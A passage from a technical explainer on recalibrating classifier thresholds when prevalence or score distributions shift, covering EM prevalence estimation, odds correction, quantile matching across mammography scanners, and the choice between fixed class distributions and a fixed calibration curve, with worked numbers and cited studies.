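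*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that the likelihood is concave in the class shares, so EM cannot stop at an inferior peak when only the share of positives has changed. When Brümmer and Garcia-Romero fitted all the parameters to speaker scores, the likelihood had two peaks.

### Correcting each item's odds

Once we have the new prevalence, we can update the probability that any item is positive. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

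odds at score s = [π / (1 − π)] × [p₁(s) / p₀(s)]

Label shift leaves the second factor unchanged. If we divide the formula for the new dataset by the formula for the source dataset, that factor cancels:

new odds = source odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [πₛ / (1 − πₛ)]

In the running example, the prevalence odds drop from 1/9 to 1/49, which multiplies every item's odds of being positive by 9/49, or about 0.18. The probability that an item with a score of 2 is positive drops from 0.33 to 0.08.

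Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, point out that the same correction holds for the share of positives within a whole range of scores. It therefore applies to precision, which is the share of positives among scores above the threshold. At a threshold of 2, the source precision is 0.804, or odds of 4.11. Multiplying those odds by 9/49 gives new odds of 0.755, or a precision of 0.43.

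### Which thresholds move

Thresholds set for recall or the false positive rate stay the same, because neither depends on prevalence. A threshold set for precision has to move, and we can use the odds correction to find the source precision it must reach. A precision of 0.80 on the new dataset is odds of 4, which requires source odds of 4 × 49/9 = 21.8, or a source precision of 0.956. In the old labeled data, the threshold for that precision is about 2.74, where recall is 0.60.

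| Prevalence | Precision at the old threshold of 2 | Threshold for a precision of 0.80 | Recall at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.99 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 2.33 | 0.75 |
| 2% | 0.43 | 2.74 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 3.03 | 0.49 |

If the negatives' scores have also risen by 0.5, as in the full version of the running example, a threshold of 2.74 gives a precision of only about 0.5.

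Thresholds based on how bad each kind of error is also move. If a missed positive is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises from 1.50 to 2.06, and if the two are equally bad, it rises from 2.23 to 2.80. The rise is 0.56 both times because the correction lowers the log odds by 1.69 at every score, and in this example the log odds increase by 3 for each point of score.

A threshold's recall doesn't depend on prevalence, so we can guarantee recall without estimating prevalence. Podkopaev and Ramdas discuss label-conditional conformal prediction, which sets a separate threshold for each class using only labeled items of that class. Suppose we have 99 labeled positives and set the threshold at the tenth lowest of their scores. A new positive is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 10%. This holds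 for any score distribution and any prevalence, as long as the new positives' scores have the same distribution as the old ones'. The 10% is an average over possible samples of 99, so a particular threshold's recall can be below 90%.

### Why the scores must be calibrated first

EM treats cᵢ as a true probability on the source dataset. Many classifiers, particularly neural networks, give scores that are too close to 0 or 1, so the odds correction starts from the wrong odds.

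*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that calibration is enough for EM to find the true prevalence with unlimited data, if the classes have different score distributions. It also gives an example where calibration is necessary. Two classes are equally common on the source dataset and follow normal curves on either side of zero, and the classifier reports one of two probabilities, depending on which side of zero an item falls. If the means are −1 and 1, the classifier is right 84% of the time. Suppose it reports 95% confidence instead, and the true prevalence on the new dataset is 20%. The classifier then flags 29.5% of the items. EM estimates the prevalence that would explain this if the classifier were right 95% of the time, which is 27%. The error grows in proportion to the shift, and collecting more unlabeled items does not reduce it.

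The usual remedy is to adjust the probabilities using labeled source items. Temperature scaling divides all the log odds by one number, which makes the classifier more or less confident overall. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant for each class, and vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier as well. Without the constants, the average probability on the source dataset may differ from the source prevalence, and EM would then estimate a shift even when there was none.

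In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) compared these remedies on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They calibrated a neural network on 2,500 labeled images and then drew 50 test sets with very uneven class shares. The table gives the mean squared error in the estimated ratio of new to old class shares, multiplied by 1,000. The confusion matrix method is a version of Lipton and colleagues' method that pulls its estimates toward no change in the class shares.

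| Calibration | Confusion matrix | EM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 |

Without calibration, EM's error was almost three times that of the confusion matrix, but with vector scaling it was less than a quarter of the confusion matrix's error. Counting predicted labels gave an error of 50.1.

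There is some disagreement about which value to use for the source prevalence πₛ when calibration is poor. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* recommends an estimate that Zhang and colleagues describe as the classifier's average output on labeled source items. In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues found that counting the labels worked better.

### How much data the correction needs

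For the corrected flagged share, the squared standard error of the prevalence estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/m + π²R(1 − R)/n₁ + (1 − π)²F(1 − F)/n₀] / (R − F)²

where m is the number of new items, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labeled positives and negatives from the source dataset. When positives are rare, the last term in the brackets often dominates. In the running example, 1,000 labeled source items and 10,000 new ones give a standard error of 0.65 percentage points, which is large compared with a prevalence of 2%. Unlimited new items would only reduce it to 0.60, but 10,000 labeled source items would reduce it to 0.30.

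With a standard error of 0.65 points, a user who wants to be 95% sure of the precision has to plan for a prevalence of about 0.9%. This raises the threshold to about 3.05 and lowers recall from 0.60 to 0.48. The calculation ignores the uncertainty in the false positive rate at the new threshold. Only about three of the 900 labeled negatives score above 2.74, so a small source dataset leaves the same problem in the tail that SPE has.

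Lipton and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of classes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n and 1/m, where n is the number of labeled source items. The error is larger when the shift is larger or the classifier is worse at telling the classes apart.

Garg and colleagues split EM's error into two parts. The first comes from having a limited number of new items and shrinks as 1/√m. The second is the calibration error on the source dataset, which shrinks as 1/√n, but only down to the error of the best curve the calibration method can produce. In their experiments, EM's mean squared error was up to ten times lower than the confusion matrix method's. They attribute the difference to the information lost by reducing scores to labels, since EM did no better than the confusion matrix method when given only labels.

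Podkopaev and Ramdas show that, in the worst case, the correction can multiply errors in the source probabilities by up to 2κ, where κ is the largest ratio of new to old class share divided by the smallest. In the running example, κ is 1.09 / 0.2 = 5.4. A larger shift therefore requires more accurate source probabilities to guarantee the same accuracy after correction.

If some labels from the new dataset are available, it is better to use them to estimate prevalence than to build a new calibration curve. Sun, Song and Hero (2023) show in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* that reducing the mean squared error of the probabilities to ε takes a number of new labels proportional to 1/ε^1.5 when building a new curve, but proportional to 1/ε when correcting a good source curve. Making the error 100 times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many new labels with a new curve and 100 times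 as many with a corrected one.

They simulated a drop in prevalence from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 source labels and 100 new ones:

| Method | Mean squared error of the probabilities |
|---|---|
| Source calibration curve, no correction | 0.019 |
| Correction for prevalence, no source calibration | 0.026 |
| New curve from the 100 new labels | 0.051 |
| Source calibration curve, then correction | 0.0034 |

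The new curve did worst because 100 labels support only four or five score ranges. Each range holds at least a fifth of the items, but only a tenth are positive, so the top range mixes positives with many negatives.

### How recent estimators compare

Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) ran the largest of the recent comparisons in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, using 42 datasets of text, images and tables with between 2 and 100 classes. They drew test sets with random class shares and ranked six methods by their error on each dataset. Two of the methods match distributions using a smooth curve for each class, built from small bumps around the source items' probabilities, instead of dividing the scores into ranges. The newer of the two measures distances between probabilities by their log ratios, so the bumps don't extend below 0 or above 1.

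They also checked how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true shares of all classes at once. The last two columns show how far this rate was from 95% on average, in percentage points. "Adjusted" means they widened or narrowed the intervals using labeled source data.

| Method | Average rank (1 is best) | Gap from 95% | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 5.7 | 74.5 | not tested |
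| Counting predicted labels | 4.6 | 60.5 | not tested |
| Confusion matrix | 4.1 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| EM | 2.5 | 25.3 | 19.5 |
| Smooth curves, ordinary distances | 2.2 | 20.3 | 12.9 |
| Smooth curves, log ratios | 1.9 | 21.7 | 12.9 |

The difference between the two smooth-curve methods was not statistically significant, but the newer one was significantly better than EM. The intervals are a bigger concern for anyone setting a threshold, because even the best ones missed their stated coverage by 13 points on average. A threshold based on the lower end of such an interval may therefore be less safe than it appears.

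Igiraneza and colleagues got better coverage with two classes. Their method uses eight score ranges, each with the same number of labeled source items. In simulations, its 90% intervals were the narrowest once the classifier's AUC reached about 0.86, and they contained the true prevalence often enough. EM had the second-narrowest intervals and was about equally accurate. On several real datasets, including film and product reviews, EM's estimates were slightly more accurate, but its intervals were usually wider.

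Igiraneza and colleagues also shifted all the scores toward the positive class by up to 5 on the log odds scale. A shift of 5 turns a probability of 50% into 99%. Their method was unaffected, because ranges with equal numbers of items depend only on the order of the scores. Versions with fixed ranges became less accurate, and their intervals contained the true value less often. However, they spread their test prevalences evenly from 0 to 100%, so few of the tests involved rare positives.

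Zhang and colleagues' method first counts the predicted labels of the items the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the rest in order of confidence, correcting each item's odds with the class shares so far and adding its most likely label to the count. On the CIFAR-10 test above, its error was 2.07 with bias-corrected temperature scaling, where EM's was 3.16, and 0.78 with vector scaling, where EM's was 0.89. But counting labels is risky when positives are rare and overlap with negatives. In the running example at 2% prevalence, only 1.4% of the items are more likely positive than not, even with perfectly corrected odds.

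A better prevalence estimate does not improve every decision. Ziegler and Czyż tried their own version of histogram matching on photographs of insects, 11% of which were beetles. Averaging the classifier's probabilities gave an estimate of 23% to 27% beetles, while their method gave at most 17%. On the smallest images, the correction raised the precision of the beetle label from 32% to 63%. But the share of beetles among insects labeled as butterflies rose from 6% to 10%. Similarly, under the most extreme shifts that Zhang and colleagues tested, correcting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly but considerably lowered recall averaged over the classes. Recall fell because the classifier began to misclassify many items from classes that had become rare.

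## What if the scores have moved but the ranking has held?

After a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, a classifier may give higher scores to images from the same mix of patients. A new microphone can likewise shift a speaker recognizer's scores. This is the reverse of label shift, because prevalence stays the same while the score distribution within each class changes. If positives still outrank negatives as well as before, only the threshold is wrong.

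Suppose a new scanner adds 1 to every score in the running example's source dataset. At the old threshold of 2, the classifier now flags 24% of items instead of 10.5%, and precision falls from 0.80 to 0.41. A threshold of 3 would restore the old performance exactly.

### Matching scores by rank

Quantile matching finds that threshold without labels by comparing ranks. On the source dataset, 10.5% of items score above 2, and on the new one, 10.5% score above 3. If only the scale has changed, these are the same kinds of items, so a score of 3 on the new dataset corresponds to a score of 2 on the source.

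Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, apply this idea to medical images under the name unsupervised prediction alignment (UPA). It has three steps:

1. For every score s, compute A(s), the share of source items that score s or lower, and B(s), the same share for the new items.
2. Build a function that turns each new score s into A⁻¹(B(s)), the source score with the same share of items at or below it. Straight lines fill the gaps between observed scores.
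3. Pass each later score from the new scanner through this function, then apply the old threshold.

This function is increasing, so it leaves the AUC unchanged. It can undo any increasing distortion of the scale, including one that stretches high scores more than low ones.

Moving the threshold from 2 to 3 would flag the same items as converting the scores. Roschewitz and colleagues prefer to convert them because doctors may also read the score itself. They found that the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.13 on the source data, 0.29 on a new scanner and 0.14 after conversion. Converting the scores therefore restores their old meaning, along with any errors they had on the source data.

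Quantile matching works only if prevalence is unchanged and the new scanner distorts both classes' scores by the same function. If the scanner raised only the negatives' scores, by 0.5, matching would move the threshold from 2 to 2.34. Precision would recover from 0.58 to 0.71, but not to the original 0.80, because the classes would overlap more.

The requirement is easiest to meet when the data stay fixed and only the classifier varies. *Seeing the Options* (2026) compares versions, from separate training runs, of a model that should abstain on some requests. With a fixed threshold, some versions abstained far more often than others. Setting each version's threshold at the same quantile of its own scores cut the spread in abstention rates by 61% to 65%. The study used labels from other tasks to choose the quantile, but a limit on how often the model may abstain could set it without labels.

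### Mammograms from four scanner makers

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a neural network to detect breast cancer on 12,285 sets of four mammograms. They set its threshold on 3,221 cases from Hologic scanners in the UK, at the point where recall equals specificity, and tested it on images from three other makers' scanners. They also tested a second network that detects cancer in small patches of tissue images. They set its threshold on data from three hospitals and tested it on images from two others that stain their tissue differently.

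For each new dataset, they fit the alignment on 1,000 randomly drawn cases (5,000 patches for tissue) without using the labels, then measured performance on 2,500 other cases (15,000 patches). They repeated this 500 times. The table gives the average Youden's index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

| New dataset | Size | Share of images with cancer | Index before alignment | Index after alignment |
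|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto scanners, Hungary | 4,152 cases | 1.8% | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens scanners, UK | 3,904 cases | 1.9% | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE scanners, UK | 4,115 cases | 1.8% | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Tissue, fourth hospital | 34,904 patches | 50% | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Tissue, fifth hospital | 85,054 patches | 50% | 0.859 | 0.863 |

On the IMS scanners, the old threshold was nearly useless. The network's AUC was about 0.89 on every scanner, according to the study's published *Peer Review File*. If the scores in the two classes follow normal curves of equal width, an index of 0.295 at that AUC means that one of recall and specificity is about 0.99 and the other is only about 0.3.

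Judged by the index alone, alignment made no difference on the other four datasets. But the index adds recall and specificity together, so a loss in one can cancel a gain in the other. The index is also flat near its peak, where Roschewitz and colleagues had put the threshold. Suppose recall and specificity are both 0.80, again with two equal normal curves, and a new scanner raises all scores by 0.3 standard deviations. Recall rises to 0.87 and specificity falls to 0.71, but the index only falls from 0.60 to 0.58. Among 10,000 images, 2% of them with cancer, the classifier would find about 15 more cancers and raise about 920 more false alarms.

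Roschewitz and colleagues therefore also plotted recall against specificity. The balance between the two had shifted substantially on all five datasets, and alignment largely restored it. They later repeated the mammography test with a threshold set for 90% specificity, and alignment also restored that specificity on all three scanners.

The largest improvement is also the hardest to attribute, because all the IMS images came from Hungary and all the others from the UK. A reviewer asked how the researchers could know that the scanner, and not the population, had moved the scores. Alignment worked whichever was the cause, but the result doesn't show how much a new scanner would shift the scores within one country.

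### New scanners, software updates and the data they need

Roschewitz and colleagues ran three simulations of the mammography classifier's use from week to week. In one, a clinic gradually replaced its Hologic scanner with an IMS one. In another, it kept the Hologic and added the IMS, so the weekly number of cases grew from 250 to 500. In the third, a software update suddenly made the Hologic images sharper. Each week, they refitted the alignment to the previous two weeks of images, separately for each scanner.

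Without alignment, recall and specificity diverged in all three simulations. With it, they stayed balanced as the scanners changed and recovered quickly after the software update. Recovery can't be immediate, because in the first week after an update the previous two weeks contain only images from before it.

Software updates cause this kind of failure in practice. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, describe a case in which an AI system began recalling about four times as many women after an update to the image processing. The change was hardly visible, and resetting the threshold brought recalls back to normal. Their own audit of 498 UK mammography systems covered seven models, and each model ran between two and seven versions of the workstation software.

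For the balanced threshold, 250 new cases, or 1,000 images, were enough to restore recall and specificity. A strict threshold needs many more cases. About a fifth of the images score above a balanced threshold, so about 200 of the 1,000 help to locate it. Only about 10 would score above a threshold that flags 1% of images, and the flagged share would be uncertain by almost a third of its value. The four images of one woman also resemble one another, so they carry less information than four independent images.

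### Does the ranking hold from scanner to scanner?

A reviewer of the UPA study doubted that the ranking generally holds when the scores move. Mammography systems differ in their X-ray sources, detectors and processing, and matching scores cannot recover an AUC that has dropped. Roschewitz and colleagues agree that UPA cannot repair a lost ranking, but answer that the ranking held for all the classifiers they tested.

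Two later studies of commercial systems are less reassuring. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three scanner models. They first applied the same threshold, a score of 23 out of 100, to all three, then used the diagnoses to find the threshold with the highest Youden's index for each scanner model.

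| Scanner | Cancers | Flagged at 23 | Recall | Specificity | Own threshold | Flagged | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 23.5% | 0.91 | 0.77 | 37 | 12.9% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Philips | 35 | 5.0% | 0.66 | 0.95 | 16 | 8.4% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GE | 21 | 22.7% | 0.91 | 0.78 | 30 | 17.2% | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The shared threshold missed about a third of the cancers on the Philips images. Even with a threshold set for Philips, the system missed 8 of the 35, and Blum and colleagues suggest that it was trained on too few Philips images. The best thresholds also flag quite different shares of women, from 8.4% to 17.2%, whereas quantile matching would flag the same share on every scanner. That comparison is rough because there are few cancers and Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same women.

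In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish images, and all three ranked women better on Philips images than on GE ones. Using thresholds set on GE images for Philips images raised the false positive rate by 63% to 442%. When the thresholds were set on Philips images and used on GE ones, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. These three systems thus did better on the scanner that was the worst case for the Swiss system, so whether the ranking holds depends on the combination of classifier and scanner.

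The right threshold depends on the women being scanned as well as the machine. When Schurz and colleagues set the threshold using only women aged 40 to 49 and applied it to all ages, the false positive rate more than doubled for all three systems. Quantile matching has the same weakness if the women in the source dataset differ in age from those scanned on the new machine.

### A change in prevalence breaks the match

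Quantile matching always flags the same share of items. If prevalence changes but the scores within each class don't, it moves a threshold that was in the right place. Suppose prevalence in the running example falls from 10% to 2% and nothing else changes. The old threshold of 2 would now flag 3.9% of the items. To keep flagging 10.5%, matching lowers the threshold to about 1.36 and flags negatives in place of the missing positives.

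| Prevalence on the new dataset | Precision at the old threshold of 2 | Threshold after matching | Recall after matching | Precision after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 2.96 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 1.54 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 2% | 0.43 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

At 2% prevalence, matching lowers precision to 0.18, compared with 0.43 if the threshold is left alone. Reaching a precision of 0.80 would require raising the threshold to 2.74, but matching lowers it. A better classifier would not help much, because precision cannot exceed 0.19 when 2% of items are positive and 10.5% are flagged. When prevalence rises to 20%, recall suffers instead, because a classifier that flags only 10.5% of items must miss nearly half of the positives.

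This problem did not affect the mammography study, even though 2.5% of its source images showed cancer and only 1.8% or 1.9% of the new ones did. With recall and specificity both at 0.80, the classifier flags 21.5% of images at the higher prevalence and 21.1% at the lower. Cancers make up so few of the flagged images that losing a quarter of them hardly changes the flagged share. Matching is therefore safest where most flags are false alarms and riskiest where high precision is required. In the tissue datasets, half of the patches showed cancer in every hospital, so differences in prevalence could not cause an error.

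Roschewitz and colleagues write that UPA addresses only changes in how images are acquired, not changes in the population, in prevalence or in how doctors label the images. In response to a reviewer, they applied it to tissue images from the original hospitals after changing only the prevalence. The scores should not have changed, but UPA altered them more the further prevalence moved. The researchers present this as a way to detect a shift, and advise against automatic correction when its cause is unknown. They suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that someone can look for other causes.

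If the new prevalence is known, resampling the source dataset to that prevalence before matching fixes the problem. Suppose prevalence has fallen to 2% and a new scanner has added 1 to every score. Plain matching puts the threshold at 2.36. After the source dataset is resampled to 2% positives, 3.9% of its items score above the old threshold of 2. In the new data, 3.9% of items score above 3, so matching puts the threshold at 3, which restores the old recall and false positive rate. Meeting a precision requirement still takes the previous section's odds correction, which raises the threshold to 3.74.

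Prevalence has to be estimated from something other than the unlabeled scores. For any prevalence, some increasing function turns the source blend at that prevalence into the new histogram, so the unlabeled scores fit every prevalence equally well, each paired with a different scanner effect. Label-shift estimators avoid this problem only by assuming that the scanner has not changed the scores. With the scanner that adds 1 to every score, correcting the flagged share would give a prevalence of 27% when it is still 10%.

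Matching can also fail when the new data come from a different system. *Lev-3B* (2026) describes a model that looks for anomalies in computer logs. Its makers chose a threshold on three systems and tested it on a fourth. The unadjusted threshold gave an F1 score of 28.4, and matching percentiles lowered it to 18.2. A plain threshold of 0.5 gave 43.3.

### Telling a scanner change from a change in prevalence

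The scores alone cannot separate the two causes, so a follow-up study also uses the images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares new images with a reference set. One test compares the classifier's scores, and the other compares general image features from a neural network trained without labels.

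If either test finds a difference, the procedure estimates the new prevalence by a label shift method, resamples the reference set to match it, and compares the image features again. If the features no longer differ, the change in prevalence caused the difference. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and the procedure compares the scores again. If resampling has removed a difference in the scores, this suggests that the prevalence has changed too. Otherwise, only the images have changed.

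Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, creating shifts by sampling different mixes of patients and scanners. With 1,000 test images, the procedure identified 95% of the prevalence changes. With about 500 images, or 250 mammography exams, it identified 89% of the acquisition changes, such as a different scanner mix. When scanner and prevalence changed together, it identified all of the combined changes in the retina photographs with 1,000 images, but only 77% in the chest X-rays and 79% in the mammograms.

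These tests may make the procedure look better than it is. Comparing scores alone detected only about a quarter of the scanner changes in the mammograms, so most changes had moved the scores very little. When a scanner moves the scores a lot, the prevalence estimate is wrong, as in the 27% example. Resampling to that wrong prevalence could make a pure scanner change look like a combined one. The procedure also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, and quantile matching is appropriate only for a new scanner.

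Real deployments mix these causes. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 London screening sites, with thresholds based on images from around 2016. After about two weeks, it was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images.

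Cancer turned up in only 0.8% of the women, so no plausible change in prevalence could explain so many flags. Most of the extra flags had to come from healthy women with higher scores. A newer scanner model was probably one reason. In the older images, the system had flagged 10.9% of women scanned with that model and 6.3% of those scanned with its predecessor.

Kelly and colleagues could not wait years for outcomes, so they reset the thresholds using the share of women the classifier flagged, aiming for no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's share. The classifier's share fell to 6.7% at one service, meeting the target, but only to 10% at the other, where the reader flagged 4.7%. The human benchmark had also changed, because readers in 2023 flagged fewer healthy women than readers in 2016. Cancer was more common in the weeks after the reset than before it, and the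 flagged share varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

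## What happens when the shift is not the kind that was assumed?

Unlabeled scores alone do not determine prevalence, so most methods assume that some property of the source dataset also holds in the new data. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) describes the new data as inheriting this property.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares the two properties that researchers most often assume carry over to new data. Label-shift methods assume that the class-conditional score distributions are fixed. Other methods assume that the calibration curve is fixed and estimate prevalence by averaging the curve over the new scores.

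The same histogram can be consistent with both assumptions, even though they lead to different thresholds. Suppose the new histogram is the one the running example produces when prevalence falls from 10% to 2% and nothing else changes. The source calibration curve fits this histogram equally well, because a calibration curve only divides the items at each score into positives and negatives.

| Property assumed fixed | Estimated prevalence | Estimated precision at a threshold of 2 | Threshold for a precision of 0.80 |
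|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional distributions | 2% | 0.43 | 2.74 |
| Calibration curve | 4.3% | 0.70 | 2.21 |

If the distributions are fixed but the user assumes a fixed curve, the threshold of 2.21 gives a precision of only 0.54, which misses the requirement. If the curve is fixed but the user assumes fixed distributions, the threshold of 2.74 gives a precision of 0.95, but recall is 0.33 when it could have been 0.54. When positives become more common instead of rarer, the first mistake lowers recall unnecessarily and the second misses the requirement.

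### Simulations with a strong and a weak classifier

Wu and Resnick simulated both kinds of shift, using 20,000 source items and 20,000 new ones each time. The scores followed Beta distributions, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1.

They drew each item's label first and then its score, to keep each class's score distribution fixed while prevalence rose from 20% to 60%. Negative scores followed a Beta(2, 5) distribution (mean 0.29). Positive scores followed a Beta(10, 2) distribution for the strong classifier (mean 0.83) and a Beta(7, 6) distribution for the weak one (mean 0.54).

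To keep the calibration curve fixed, the simulation drew each score first and then its label. The scores came from a mixture of Beta(10, 2) and Beta(2, 5), and the share from Beta(10, 2) rose from 20% to 60%. The strong classifier's calibration curve climbs from near 0% to near 100% around a score of 0.6, while the weak classifier's rises only from 27% to 38% over the whole range of scores.

They then estimated the new prevalence under each assumption, using labels for at most 2,000 source items chosen evenly across the score scale. Because this sampling distorts the class-conditional distributions but not the calibration curve, they derived the distributions from the fitted curve and the full source histogram.

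| Property actually fixed | Classifier | Source prevalence | New prevalence | Estimate if distributions are fixed | Estimate if curve is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Distributions | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate when the assumption about the shift was right. When it was wrong, the strong classifier was off by 7 and 3 points in the two cases, and the weak classifier by 36 and 65. The confidence intervals did not reflect these errors because they cover only sampling error. The interval around the 23.9% estimate, for example, ran from 22.6% to 25.7%.

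The 23.9% is hard to reproduce from the published settings. With the Beta curves that Wu and Resnick list, the exact calibration curve gives about 33%, which is still 27 points too low.

### Why one assumption damps changes and the other amplifies them

The difference is easiest to see with a single threshold. Let q be the flagged share, P the source precision and M the share of positives among the unflagged source items. If we treat P and M as fixed, the estimated prevalence is

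π = qP + (1 − q)M

so a change in q changes the estimate by (P − M) times as much. If we treat recall and the false positive rate as fixed instead, the estimate is (q − F) / (R − F), and a change in q changes it by 1 / (R − F) times as much. P − M and R − F are both less than 1 for any imperfect classifier, so the first estimate moves less than the flagged share and the second moves more.

A weak classifier with a recall (R) of 0.6 and a false positive rate (F) of 0.4 flags half of the source items when the source prevalence is 50%. The share of positives is then 0.6 among flagged items (P) and 0.4 among unflagged items (M). When the flagged share rises to 60% on new data, the estimated prevalence is 52% if P and M stay fixed, but 100% if R and F stay fixed. For a classifier with a recall of 0.95, a false positive rate of 0.05 and the same source prevalence, the two estimates are 59% and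 61%.

A fixed curve also limits the estimate to the curve's range. In the weak simulation, the estimate could not have been below 27% or above 38%, whatever the new scores were. Fixed distributions impose no such limit, and Wu and Resnick note that the estimate can reach 0% or 100%.

The same errors affect precision, which is the prevalence among the flagged items. When the weak classifier's curve was fixed, no threshold could give a precision above 0.38. But the estimated prevalence was 98%, which implies that flagging every item would give a precision of 0.98. A user who needed a precision of 0.90 would conclude that any threshold was good enough.

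Moreo proves that a perfect method for estimating prevalence in any group of items would also give a perfect calibration curve and a perfect estimate of accuracy, and that a perfect method for either of those would give the prevalence. Estimating precision therefore also requires the assumptions needed to estimate prevalence.

### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick applied both assumptions to comments on news stories in 2022. They scored the comments with Perspective API, a Google classifier that rates toxicity. For each story, they took the same number of comments from each of Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, so that a controversial story could not count more on one platform than on another.

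For the source dataset, they used comments from August 2021 and had crowdworkers label about 1,150 from each platform. Five workers judged each comment, and the majority vote set its label. They then estimated the share of toxic comments in every week of 2022 without new labels. Their estimates were 12.93% on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit.

The choice of assumption affected the weekly estimates much more than sampling error did. As in the simulations, assuming fixed distributions gave more extreme values than assuming a fixed curve. When a week's scores were lower than in August 2021, the estimate from fixed distributions fell further. Toward the end of 2022, Twitter/X appeared less toxic than Reddit with fixed distributions but more toxic with a fixed curve.

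In May 2022, Perspective API itself changed and began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick fitted a separate calibration curve for the new version, using the same labeled comments. The fixed-distribution estimates still dropped sharply after the change, while the fixed-curve estimates rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter/X. The true share of toxic comments is unlikely to have changed so suddenly, so Wu and Resnick concluded that the fixed curve suits this task better.

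They recommend a similar check for other tasks, which is to apply two independent classifiers and prefer the assumption under which their estimates agree. But assuming a fixed curve damps the estimates, which helps them agree even if the curve is not really fixed. In the simulation where the weak classifier gave 24% instead of 60%, a second classifier of the same kind would also have given about 24%. Agreement under fixed distributions is stronger evidence, because that assumption magnifies any discrepancy between the classifiers.

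### Does the label produce the features?

Wu and Resnick suggest choosing the assumption based on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Whether reviewers recommend a product shapes what they write, which suggests fixed distributions. Whether other shoppers find the review helpful depends on what it contains, which suggests a fixed curve. They put toxicity in the second group because a comment's words lead readers to judge it toxic.

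This reasoning supports fixed distributions better than a fixed curve, because a fixed curve also requires the score to capture everything in the features that helps predict the label. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves this requirement for cases where every kind of item in the new data also appears in the source.

Applying a threshold discards information even when the score preserves it. In Tasche's example, a single feature is normally distributed within each class, with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for negatives and 1.5 for positives, and 30% of the source items are positive. The new items have a mean of 2.5, but the probability of being positive at each feature value stays the same. The true new prevalence is about 76%. If we flag every item above 1 and carry over the source precision and the share of positives among unflagged items, we estimate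 about 60%. This is too low because the new flagged items lie further above the threshold than the source ones did.

Methods designed for covariate shift have not always beaten a simpler approach. Moreo trained language models to classify reviews from one of three websites, then gradually replaced the test reviews with reviews from another. Two published calibration methods for covariate shift did no better than an ordinary calibration curve from the original website. Some methods that Moreo adapted from related problems did better.

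The causal argument for fixed distributions can also fail. A disease causes its symptoms, but the recorded symptoms also depend on how someone asks about them, as Ber and Haramaty (2020) point out in *Domain Adaptation in Highly Imbalanced and Overlapping Datasets*. If a medical chatbot changes its questions, patients with the same disease will report different symptoms.

### Small changes matter most when positives are rare

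When positives are rare, a small change in the negatives' distribution can look like a large change in prevalence. Suppose prevalence in the running example is 2% and the false positive rate at the threshold of 2 rises from 2.3% to 3.3%. Correcting the flagged share with the old rate gives an estimated prevalence of 3.2% and an estimated precision of 0.55, but the true precision is 0.34.

Ber and Haramaty explain that the problem gets worse when a rare class overlaps with a common one, because the classifier then recognizes only a small fraction of the rare class. A slight change in the rare class's features can multiply that fraction or reduce it to zero. Averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels makes the estimate change more smoothly.

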